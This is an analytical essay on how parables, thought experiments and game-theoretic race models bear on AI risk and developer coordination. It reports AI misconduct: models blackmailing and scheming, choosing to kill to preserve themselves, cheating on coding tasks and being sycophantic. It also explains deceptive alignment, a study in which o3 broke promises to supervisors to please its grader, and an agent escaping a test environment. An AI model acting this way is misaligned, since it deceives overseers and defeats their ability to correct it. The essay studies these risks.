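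Another reader agreed that gradient descent reaches every parameter, but countered that it does so only through a simple scoring function and a fixed rule for making adjustments, both of which would fit easily into DNA. On this view, reaching every parameter is not the same as controlling what each one does. This is a disagreement about how training works, and both sides can argue it without the aliens or Mink. A parable is useful when it leads readers to such a question, provided that they go on to examine it.

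Yudkowsky and Soares also cite things that AI models have done. Their online appendix lists six kinds of behaviour:

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, blackmailed and schemed.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
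- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

So the charge that the book has only stories is too strong, although this evidence is not in the chapter where it is most needed. But Barnett and colleagues argue that all six cases are human failings, and rare ones, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better than Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of "alien drives".

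Yudkowsky and Soares compare the alien theory with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice, while the other side compares it with the theory that AI drives are human-like. Suppose, for illustration, that a record like this one had a 60 percent chance of arising if AI drives are alien, 60 percent if they are human-like and 20 percent if niceness is easy. The record would then favor alien drives over easy niceness by a likelihood ratio of 3, but it would not favor either alien or human-like drives over the other, because that ratio is 1. So the record can count heavily against easy niceness without showing that AI drives are alien. The case for a halt may not depend on alien drives anyway, since, as another reader pointed out, a single superintelligent *human* with selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

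### Real evidence inside a fictional dialogue

Yudkowsky's dialogue "On Fleshling Safety" (2025) raises a harder problem, because its most persuasive facts are true. Yudkowsky recommends reading the 23,000-word dialogue as nonfiction in a fictional frame. Its main characters are two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius. Trapaucius once seeded a distant planet with simple self-copying chemicals, and on a later visit found soft-bodied creatures there making hand axes and bows. Klurl fears that they may become dangerous. Trapaucius thinks this is absurd, because their hands would shred before they could spin a centrifuge fast enough to enrich uranium. Klurl answers that clever creatures with weak hands build stronger ones. The robots later argue about whether the "fleshlings" will turn out obedient to their creator, but the planet is Earth, so readers already know how they turned out.

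One commenter objected that this covertly brings real evidence into the argument through fiction and makes the refutations look stronger than they are. Klurl worries about one narrow outcome, and it happens because Yudkowsky chose a planet where it does. The commenter parodied the method with a story about a machine that displays a random ten-digit number. One character worries that the next number will be 8,888,888,888. A friend spends thousands of words giving increasingly silly reasons to doubt it, the worrier dismisses them, and then the number comes up. The friend's reasons were silly, but the worrier never had any reason to expect that number. The commenter also noted that although prayers and lottery wins are real, a story in which someone prays and then wins is still fictional evidence that prayer works.

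Another commenter defended the dialogue on almost opposite grounds, arguing that drawing examples from the real Earth may be the only way for such a story to avoid fictional evidence, because readers could always doubt that an invented planet was possible. Klurl also claims only that Trapaucius has no right to rule out nuclear weapons, not that he himself can foresee them in particular, and he says at one point that it can be better to admit ignorance. The commenter considered a story fair when its outcome is representative. For example, a story about a character who fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds is a fair advertisement for woodworking classes. The commenter conceded that the string of lucky examples might lead some readers to think the future is more predictable than it is.

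The defence holds for claims about what is possible, but the objection holds for claims about what is likely. Trapaucius argues that creatures with weak hands and little energy cannot make a nuclear weapon. Humans had both limitations and made one, which refutes his argument as thoroughly as any laboratory result could. It does not show that creatures who make hand axes *usually* go on to build reactors. Another reader noted that if someone seeded many Earths, very few might ever produce a technological civilization. Klurl also goes beyond keeping an open mind and sets off for the planet at once. To justify the hurry, he needs at least a rough probability, and he can't get one from a single planet chosen by the author.

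A parable can also refute an argument that its real opponents do not make. Trapaucius thinks obedience is the natural way for any mind to think. As another commenter pointed out, people who are optimistic about present AI systems mostly argue instead that models learn from human writing what it is to follow instructions, and that further training then picks out this behaviour well enough for practical purposes. Trapaucius can lose every exchange without weakening that view. One of the most useful ways to apply Dennett's test to any dialogue is to change it so that the losing character has the best available argument.

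### An intuition pump with visible settings

An author can make the test much easier by stating what varies and by how much. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, AI Futures Project, 2025) asks how much faster AI would improve once AI did all the research. This matters for coordination because it affects how much time governments would have to negotiate. The paper imagines three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

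| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at leading companies | Typical of a leading company that expanded fast | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

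NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp stands for the same company after AI researchers have replaced its staff. Its 50 years represent one calendar year of thinking at 50 times human speed, and its figures are close to estimates in *AI 2027*.

The argument starts with SlowCorp, which most people expect to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of the time. If losing that much labour slows research by a factor of 10, gaining at least as much should speed it up by a similar factor. Greenblatt's best guess is a 20-fold speedup, which means a year's progress in AI algorithms would take about two and a half weeks. A reader who expects automation to change little has to explain why SlowCorp would achieve so much less than NormalCorp.

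The step from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp assumes that losing and gaining labour have roughly symmetrical effects, and Greenblatt and Lifland list reasons why they might not. One is that extra workers help less and less. To allow for this, they give AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's workforce and SlowCorp a fifth of it, and treat the two changes as about equal in effect, since 5<sup>0.7</sup> and 50<sup>0.3</sup> are both a little over 3. Another reason is that research needs labour and computing together, as wheat needs land and water. A farm with a hundredth of its water loses most of its crop, but a hundred times more water barely helps. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research had already grown more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without becoming useless.

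Readers could therefore dispute particular numbers. One reader of Greenblatt and Lifland's post calculated that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and a week to use them. Today's research methods suit today's ratio of people to chips, so a company suddenly put in that position would struggle. The reader then changed one assumption and imagined a SlowCorp that had always worked under these limits. It would have automated its experiments long ago and learned to finish its largest training runs in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the reader reported having no intuition about how much slower.

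Dennett's test worked here as it should. Part of the expected slowdown came from the shock of the change rather than the shortage of labour, and no corresponding shock speeds up a company that gains labour. The objection removes one reason for confidence in a factor of 10 or 20, though it does not prove that automation would bring only a small acceleration. The reader could find the weak point because the table set out the thought experiment's settings. The dragon parable has no such table, so a critic has to work out its settings before changing any of them.

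### A thought experiment that researchers could test

In 2022, when there was less evidence about how advanced models behave, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a careful case for using thought experiments as a guide. He argued that models often gain new abilities as they grow, without anyone designing them, so extending present trends will miss important changes. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) recommended reasoning from several kinds of comparison, or "anchors". Current models and human beings are two anchors, and researchers can generate more through thought experiments, such as asking what a perfect optimizer would do. He wanted researchers to state their assumptions clearly, explain the consequences in detail and connect them to present-day work. He also considered thought experiments unreliable on details. Early ones had imagined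 a single AI far ahead of all other technology, whereas he expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

In *Anchor weights for ML*, he gives current models a weight of 4, complex systems such as brains and economies 3, and thought experiments 2. He would have accepted twice as much weight on thought experiments as on current models, but he considered a ratio of 5 to 1 indefensible in either direction. By that standard, it is a mistake to dismiss a parable merely because it lacks experiments, or to rely on parables alone.

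*ML systems will have weird failure modes* uses *deceptive alignment* as its worked example. It assumes a model that cares about the future and has an aim different from the one its trainers reward. If the model pursues its own aim during training, the trainers' corrections will change that aim. If it does what they reward, they won't correct it, and it can pursue its own aim after release. If training lasts 100 steps and use after release lasts 10,000, the model gives up 100 steps of pursuing its own aim to get 10,000. Throughout training, it looks exactly like a model that shares its trainers' aim.

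Steinhardt at first found this crazy, then realised it seemed so because it required long-term planning and an understanding of the training process, which models of the time lacked but might acquire. He still had doubts, partly because a well-behaved model would score just as well in training, so the scores wouldn't favour a deceptive one. He also wrote that complex stories about the future are almost always wrong. He ended up expecting something like the story, but with many details different.

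Four years later, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested part of it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They asked whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. These look identical when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

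Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. In the late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. In an early version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. On average across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the late versions also chose what they believed the grader rewarded more often than the early ones did.

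This confirms some of what Steinhardt's thought experiment assumed, namely that a model can form beliefs about what its training rewards and behave well or badly because of them. It does not confirm that the model has a separate long-term aim, because the method cannot distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect something else. The numbers also come from particular tasks and from a model without the safety training a released product would have. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its starting rate, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest.

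The result also meets Barnett and colleagues' demand for predictions about existing systems, at least for this argument related to the book's, because the gap could have stayed flat and did not. It supports the dragon parable in one respect: the keepers cannot trust a young dragon's good manners, since o3's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. But the parable also stipulates that the keepers cannot discover this while the dragon is small, and Højmark and colleagues were able to discover it in o3.

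## Do models of an AI race show that developers cannot coordinate?

Researchers could test part of Steinhardt's thought experiment because they had copies of o3 to train. Nobody can rerun the competition between AI developers under different rules, so economists and philosophers study it with formal models instead. Many of these models end in a race that leaves everyone worse off. That result seems to confirm that a slowdown is hopeless, but the models are false as descriptions. Most have two developers, each with a single mind and a known payoff for every outcome, and no real company or government is like that.

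### How a false model can inform

One of the best-known false models is about housing. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling scattered two kinds of counters over a board and left some squares empty. Each counter stands for a household that wants some minimum share of its neighbours, say a third, to be of its own kind. A household that has too few similar neighbours moves to an empty square where it has enough. Each move can lead to others, because the household's former neighbours of the same kind now have one fewer like them nearby. By the time no household wants to move, the board has usually split into large blocks of a single kind, although every household would have accepted a mixed area.

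Schelling's model shows that mild preferences can produce a sharply segregated city, so sharp segregation doesn't prove that residents want it. The model doesn't show that mild preferences segregated Chicago, where racial covenants and discriminatory mortgage lending kept Black families out of white areas. Philosophers call an account of how something could come about a *how-possibly* explanation, and an account of how it did come about a *how-actually* explanation. Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation of segregation, but a how-actually explanation of segregation in Chicago requires studying Chicago.

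Economists nevertheless feel that they learn something about real cities from Schelling's board, and Robert Sugden tried to explain why in *Credible Worlds* (2000). On his account, Schelling made up a separate world rather than simplifying a real city, and readers reason from it to real cities much as they might reason from Boston to Philadelphia. They do so because the invented city seems as though it could exist, like a character in a realistic novel. This works well for households, since most readers have moved house or watched a neighbourhood change. Few have taken part in a race for a weapon, and none in a race for superintelligence, so their sense that a race model is credible deserves less trust.

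A modeller can also change the assumptions and see whether the result survives, which is called *robustness analysis*. The biologist Richard Levins summed up its appeal in 1966: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Schelling's result holds up well, as Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend found in 2007 that the board can segregate even when every household likes a perfectly mixed neighbourhood best. But the philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins that the lies may not be independent. If every version of a model shares a false assumption, that assumption may be what produces the result. For example, if households move for free in every version of Schelling's model, those versions cannot show what happens in a city where rents keep households in place.

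### One number in a two-developer game

Suppose two AI developers each choose between caution and racing. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other.

| | The other is cautious | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Caution** | 3 | 0 |
| **Racing** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If a developer gets 4 from racing alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both developers race and get 1 each. If it gets only 2, because a rushed system endangers the developer that built it as well as everyone else, the game is a trust dilemma, in which joint caution is an equilibrium as well as joint racing.

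Whether a developer should be cautious in the trust dilemma depends on what it expects the other developer to do. If it thinks the other will be cautious with probability *p*, its average payoff is 3*p* from caution and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Caution is better when *p* is above 50 percent. If the payoff from racing alone is *T* instead of 2, caution is better when *p* is above 1/(4 − *T*).

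| Payoff from racing alone | Caution is better if the chance that the other is cautious exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 67% |
| 2.9 | 91% |
| 3 or more | No chance is high enough |

The story of an inevitable race therefore depends on one number, and changes when that number passes 3. Just below 3, joint caution is possible but needs almost complete trust. With the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, where joint restraint is worth 10, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma requires so little trust only because they gave joint restraint such a high payoff.

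If the prize for racing alone is worth 4, disaster is worth 0, and *d* is the chance that racing alone ends in disaster, then racing alone is worth 4(1 − *d*), which is below 3 when *d* is above 25 percent. If disaster is instead worth −4, because extinction is much worse than losing a market, racing alone is worth less than 3 when *d* is above just 12.5 percent. Two people who agree about the technology, the rival and the prize can therefore still disagree about whether a race is inevitable, because one considers extinction worse than the other does.

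The game doesn't require greedy developers either. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagined a developer who sees an 80 percent chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. A developer who cares only about humanity's survival would then have reason not to stop alone. Its rival may believe the same about itself. But if both would put the chance at 95 percent after a joint slowdown, each prefers slowing down to racing, as long as it is sure the other will too. The result again depends on a figure that the original argument leaves out, in this case the chance that things go well after a joint slowdown.

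### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a matter of degree. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

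Success is worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as disaster.

The simplest version assumes that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Suppose all the teams choose the same *s* and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

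1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success by *e*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*.
3. If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.
4. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that comes to more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

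Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

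This race is more dangerous when there are more teams or more enmity between them. It is safer when *μ* is higher, because skill then matters more than cutting corners on safety. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own or their rivals' skill. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that knows the runner-up is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm.

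The model is a warning about what competition can do, but it cannot show that developers are unable to coordinate. Its teams choose once, separately, and have no way to make or enforce an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues work out what happens without coordination, and they suggest agreements between teams as a way to escape it. The lack of agreements is an assumption of the model, so the model can't prove that such agreements would fail. Even without agreements, two of the twelve cases in the table have no risk, though this depends on another assumption, that any team willing to go slowly can be completely safe.

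### What later models change

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to two countries that can either race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.

The freedom to set *C* above 1, which Roussel and colleagues present as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, is a smaller change than it seems. Adding *C* to every payoff and dividing by 1 + *C* changes no decision, and it turns their payoffs into the older ones with *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*). A worse catastrophe therefore has the same effect on decisions as less enmity between the rivals. The two models differ more in the choices they allow. Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with a yes-or-no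 decision, which produces outcomes that the older model lacks.

Take two evenly matched countries, a winner who takes everything (*W* = 1) and little uncertainty about who would win. The formulas then give three ranges:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth, both countries race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, joint racing and a joint pause are both equilibria.
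- Above 8.9 times, each country pauses even if the other races.

Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. Unevenly matched countries can also reach a lopsided equilibrium, where the leader pauses and the country behind it keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake.

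So the model refutes the claim that a pause must be against a country's interest. It does not show whether governments rate the harm of a catastrophe above 1.6 or 8.9. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising, citing opinion polls, open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. These are signs of concern, but none measures how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat, and President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office. The model also assumes that a paused country can still win and that, if it does, its AI is perfectly safe. If ten years of delay would leave a 10 percent risk, pausing would be worth less.

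A single game can pass through all the possible stories as one number changes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the number is the maximum risk of losing everything, which a company faces if it is unsafe in every round. For companies that stick to one policy throughout, the results are:

| Maximum risk | Equilibrium | What kind of game it is |
|---|---|---|
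| Below 13% | Both unsafe | Racing is also the best joint outcome |
| 13% to 51% | Both unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 52% to 92% | Both safe, or both unsafe | Trust dilemma |
| Above 92% | Both safe | Caution needs no trust |

These boundaries are high because the prize is large and a disaster harms only the company that has it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race of the same expected length, in which a company that has a disaster loses its own winnings while its rival keeps any it has. These rules do not cover a disaster that destroys both companies.

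In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster hits both firms, and each firm can react as the other speeds up or slows down. A firm's profit grows with its own progress at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *β*, while safety research advances at a fraction *g* of the fastest possible pace of development. Pacing becomes an equilibrium once the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which racing brings disaster, reaches (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, pacing is an equilibrium once the hazard reaches 0.5, and racing remains one until it passes 1.

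In an example with a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms each get a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. Yet a firm with a small lead won't slow down first against a rival that always races, because its payoff would fall slightly, from 0.3448 to 0.3396, or 1.5 percent. Both firms can therefore be stuck in a race even though each would do better if both paced.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its newest system until release, it can build a longer lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. The finding seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose model teams are safest when they know least. The results differ because the players can use information differently. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use knowledge of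 a rival only to judge how much they need to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch for cheating and punish it by racing. Neither paper settles whether AI companies should reveal what they have built, but the comparison shows that it matters whether their rivals could respond in time.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion with a shorter argument. It scores a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability down, any country that pauses alone lowers its score, so both race. But the formula has no term for disaster, so a country that is ahead scores well even if it is about to lose control of its AI and perish. The paper defends this by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control is a prospective one. That is a claim about what governments care about, which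 is what the two sides of the debate dispute. The formula assumes this claim, so deriving a prisoner's dilemma from it adds no evidence for either side.

In every race model where a disaster harms the developer who causes it, joint caution is stable if the harm is great enough, so that result is robust. The claim that racing is inevitable is not robust, because it fails when one payoff changes. But Orzack and Sober's objection applies to the hopeful result too, since the models share assumptions that may be false. Nearly all the recent models have just two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding a third or fourth would narrow the conditions for a moratorium, and they note that real governments also contain parties focused on the next election. Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed of safety research in advance, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so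 players in those models cannot use a pause to move researchers from capabilities to safety.

Calling AI development a "race" also assumes that rivalry is the source of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to go fast into impatience, indifference to the harm a disaster would do to others, and the contest for the prize. The first two would still push a company with no competitors to go fast, so an agreement between rivals could end the contest and leave a monopolist that is still impatient.

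### Moloch and the fish farms

Many people who believe an AI race is inevitable encountered the idea in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, and most did not learn it from a mathematical model. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* he represents a whole civilization that destroys its young. Alexander uses the name for competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they value. He gives so many examples, including arms races, overworked students and corrupt politics, that they begin to look like the work of one enemy.

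The essay's clearest example is a small prose model in which a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm would earn \$1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm \$1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out their profits. If all the farms install filters, at \$300 a month each, every farm earns \$700. A farmer called Steve switches his off. He saves \$300, loses \$1 to his own waste and earns \$999, while everyone else drops to \$699. Others copy him, and the lake fills with waste again.

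Dennett's test works well here if we change the number of farms but keep the total damage from each farm's waste at \$1,000 a month. With ten farms, each one's waste costs every farm \$100, so a farmer still saves money by switching off a \$300 filter. With three farms the cost is about \$333, and Steve leaves his filter on without any agreement or goodwill, because his own share of the damage would cost him more than the filter does. The fewer the farms, the more of the damage falls on the farmer who causes it, and only a handful of companies lead the field in AI. A company that caused a disaster would also suffer its full effects. But Steve knows exactly what his waste will cost him, whereas a developer can persuade itself that its own system will be safe. Steve also saves only \$300 a month by switching off his filter, while a developer might hope that winning the race would give it power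 over everyone else.

The fish farms are a good how-possibly explanation. They show that a thousand sensible people can ruin something they all value. But the essay's long list of examples isn't a robustness test, since Alexander chose cases in which competition had its worst effects. He acknowledges that it doesn't always have them, and lists coordination among the forces that hold Moloch back, along with physical limits and spare resources.

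Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, in effect replied in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), where she answered friends and colleagues who feared that AI would kill everyone but dismissed slowing it down as impossible. Grace pointed out that people often hold back from valuable technology. Biologists paused some genetic engineering in the 1970s, nobody sells human clones, and caution has delayed much useful medical research. Much of this restraint happened without a world government. She also questioned the payoffs, as Katzke and Futerman did later. An arms race makes sense if the winner keeps the prize, but in what she called a "suicide race" the winner dies with everyone else. In a later article for *Time*, she compared AI to treasure on the far side of a frozen lake. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but someone who fears that a neighbour will run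 may run first and break the ice.

Grace's examples are stronger evidence than the fish farms because they happened, and they refute the claim that people never give up a profitable technology. They are less useful for judging what would happen with superintelligence, since a country that cloned people would not expect to dominate its rivals for ever. The closest parallel is biological weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after signing the treaty that banned them. Even so, Grace is right to focus the argument on payoffs, because someone who says that AI is an arms race has to defend a particular set of them rather than rely on a general sense that Moloch always wins.

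### Who has been telling the story of the race

If the two countries face a trust dilemma, a change in belief alone can start a race. With a payoff of 2 for racing alone, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to do the same. If somebody persuades it that the chance is 40 percent, it should race, even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed. So it matters who has been persuading Washington, and with what evidence.

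Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story of an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Opponents of a California bill on safety testing used the same argument in 2024. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules.

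A company seeking contracts or lighter regulation would tell this story whether or not China was racing, so the telling is little evidence for or against it (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Transformer instead cites China's conduct as evidence that the story is false. The government's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, focuses on spreading AI through industry and never mentions superintelligence. The state has also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a national project would need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise concludes that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

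There is also some evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a path to superintelligence and investments of more than \$53 billion. Governments also hide military projects, so a public plan that doesn't mention superintelligence is only weak evidence that no secret project exists. Still, China may well be competing hard to use AI without racing to build superintelligence, and these two kinds of competition call for different responses. Talk of a race can also make it harder to argue for safety. After the United States published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

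### Two announcements on one day

Models of an AI race can now be compared with what companies have recently done. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next AI model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial for a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

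On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI had also disclosed pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. The proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

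Someone who believes that no company will ever slow down while its rivals carry on has to explain away the pause and the delay, which may not be hard. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues, so six weeks without pretraining set the company back by far less than six weeks. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could accept a delay that small for the sake of its reputation.

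OpenAI's proposal is even less useful for telling the two games apart, because players in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma would gain from an enforceable agreement and so have reason to propose one. Their actions without an agreement are more informative, especially if those actions require a sacrifice.

Amodei's broader strategy is to try to change the payoffs. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts better staff, and its competitors copy the practice to win them back. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice decided their choice. In the two-developer game, this raises the 0 that a cautious developer gets against a racer. If it rose above 1, and a developer racing alone still got 2, caution would be the best choice whatever the other developer did, and neither would need to trust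 the other. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well. The strategy could then raise one payoff for caution while making every rival more certain that it faces a racer.

Waiting periods would provide a better test than the six-week delay. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Without such a law, Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days, as an experiment. If it did so throughout the period of fastest progress, the estimated delays would be about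 two weeks and four weeks, respectively. That would set a company back by much more than two or three days in a close race, and a developer that believed racing was always the better choice would have little reason to accept it.

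## Does a well-coordinated fictional world show that better coordination is possible?

Amodei wants new rules for AI companies that are already racing. Yudkowsky has spent years describing dath ilan, a fictional civilization that gets out of bad equilibria so easily that such a race would hardly start. Some readers compare dath ilan with Earth and conclude that people here could coordinate far better than they do.

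### How dath ilan began and changed

Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan in 2014 in a post called "My April Fools' Day Confession". He posed as an average man from dath ilan who had woken up in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body, and whose supposedly original ideas were common knowledge at home. A speech called *Dath Ilan*, written for a midwinter gathering known as the Secular Solstice, retells the story of why Earth was slow to adopt electric cars:

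1. Long-range electric cars need expensive batteries. A network of self-driving cars would get round this by sending a long-range car only to people making long trips.
2. Self-driving cars struggle with pedestrians and deer, but would have a much easier job in tunnels.
3. Petrol cars would fill the tunnels with fumes, so the tunnels need electric cars.

Each change has to wait for the others. In dath ilan, children learn about equilibria like this at nine, and they grow up thinking it virtuous to help people escape them. As soon as batteries and computers were good enough, dath ilan built the whole system, first in a test city. The speech concludes that "Earth could be dath ilan".

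Readers can check this mechanism without believing in dath ilan. Lille has run driverless electric trains through tunnels since 1983, which it could do because one authority planned the trains and tunnels together. But a tunnel for a metro line costs far less than tunnels for a whole city's cars. Earth may lack citywide car tunnels because they are too expensive, which better coordination would not change.

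On 1 April 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions about dath ilan on Facebook, still in character as someone from that world. In one answer, which Thomas Kwa quotes in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving ai alignment*, he guessed that his home world's leaders see advanced AI as a big problem and have kept quiet about it. In another, he said that dath ilani authors try not to make fantasy worlds more attractive than reality. The hero of a respectable dath ilani fantasy novel starts with a disadvantage and has to reform an awful place, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's character was doing on Earth.

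He later reworked dath ilan for a series of collaborative online stories. The median person there now resembles Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Ravid put the average IQ at 143 by Earth's standards, which about one person in 500 reaches here. Dath ilan reached that average over generations by subsidising some people to have more children. A billion people live under one world government, which taxes land and advertising but not income. A group called the Keepers, trained much more rigorously in reasoning than other citizens, acts as a counterweight to the government. Dath ilan has also hidden its entire history, including its old books and cities.

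### From a consistent story to a claim about Earth

The argument from dath ilan to Earth has roughly these steps:

1. An author can describe dath ilan without contradicting himself.
2. So a civilization could coordinate that well.
3. Dath ilan's people are human.
4. So a human civilization could coordinate that well.
5. People on Earth could change whatever makes Earth different from dath ilan.
6. So Earth could coordinate far better than it does.

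The first four steps concern possibility, and the last two concern feasibility. The first step is less secure than it looks, because a vivid description can hide an impossibility, as in Norton's example of the motor and generator. But the fifth step is the weakest, because several of Yudkowsky's stipulations concern things people on Earth cannot readily change.

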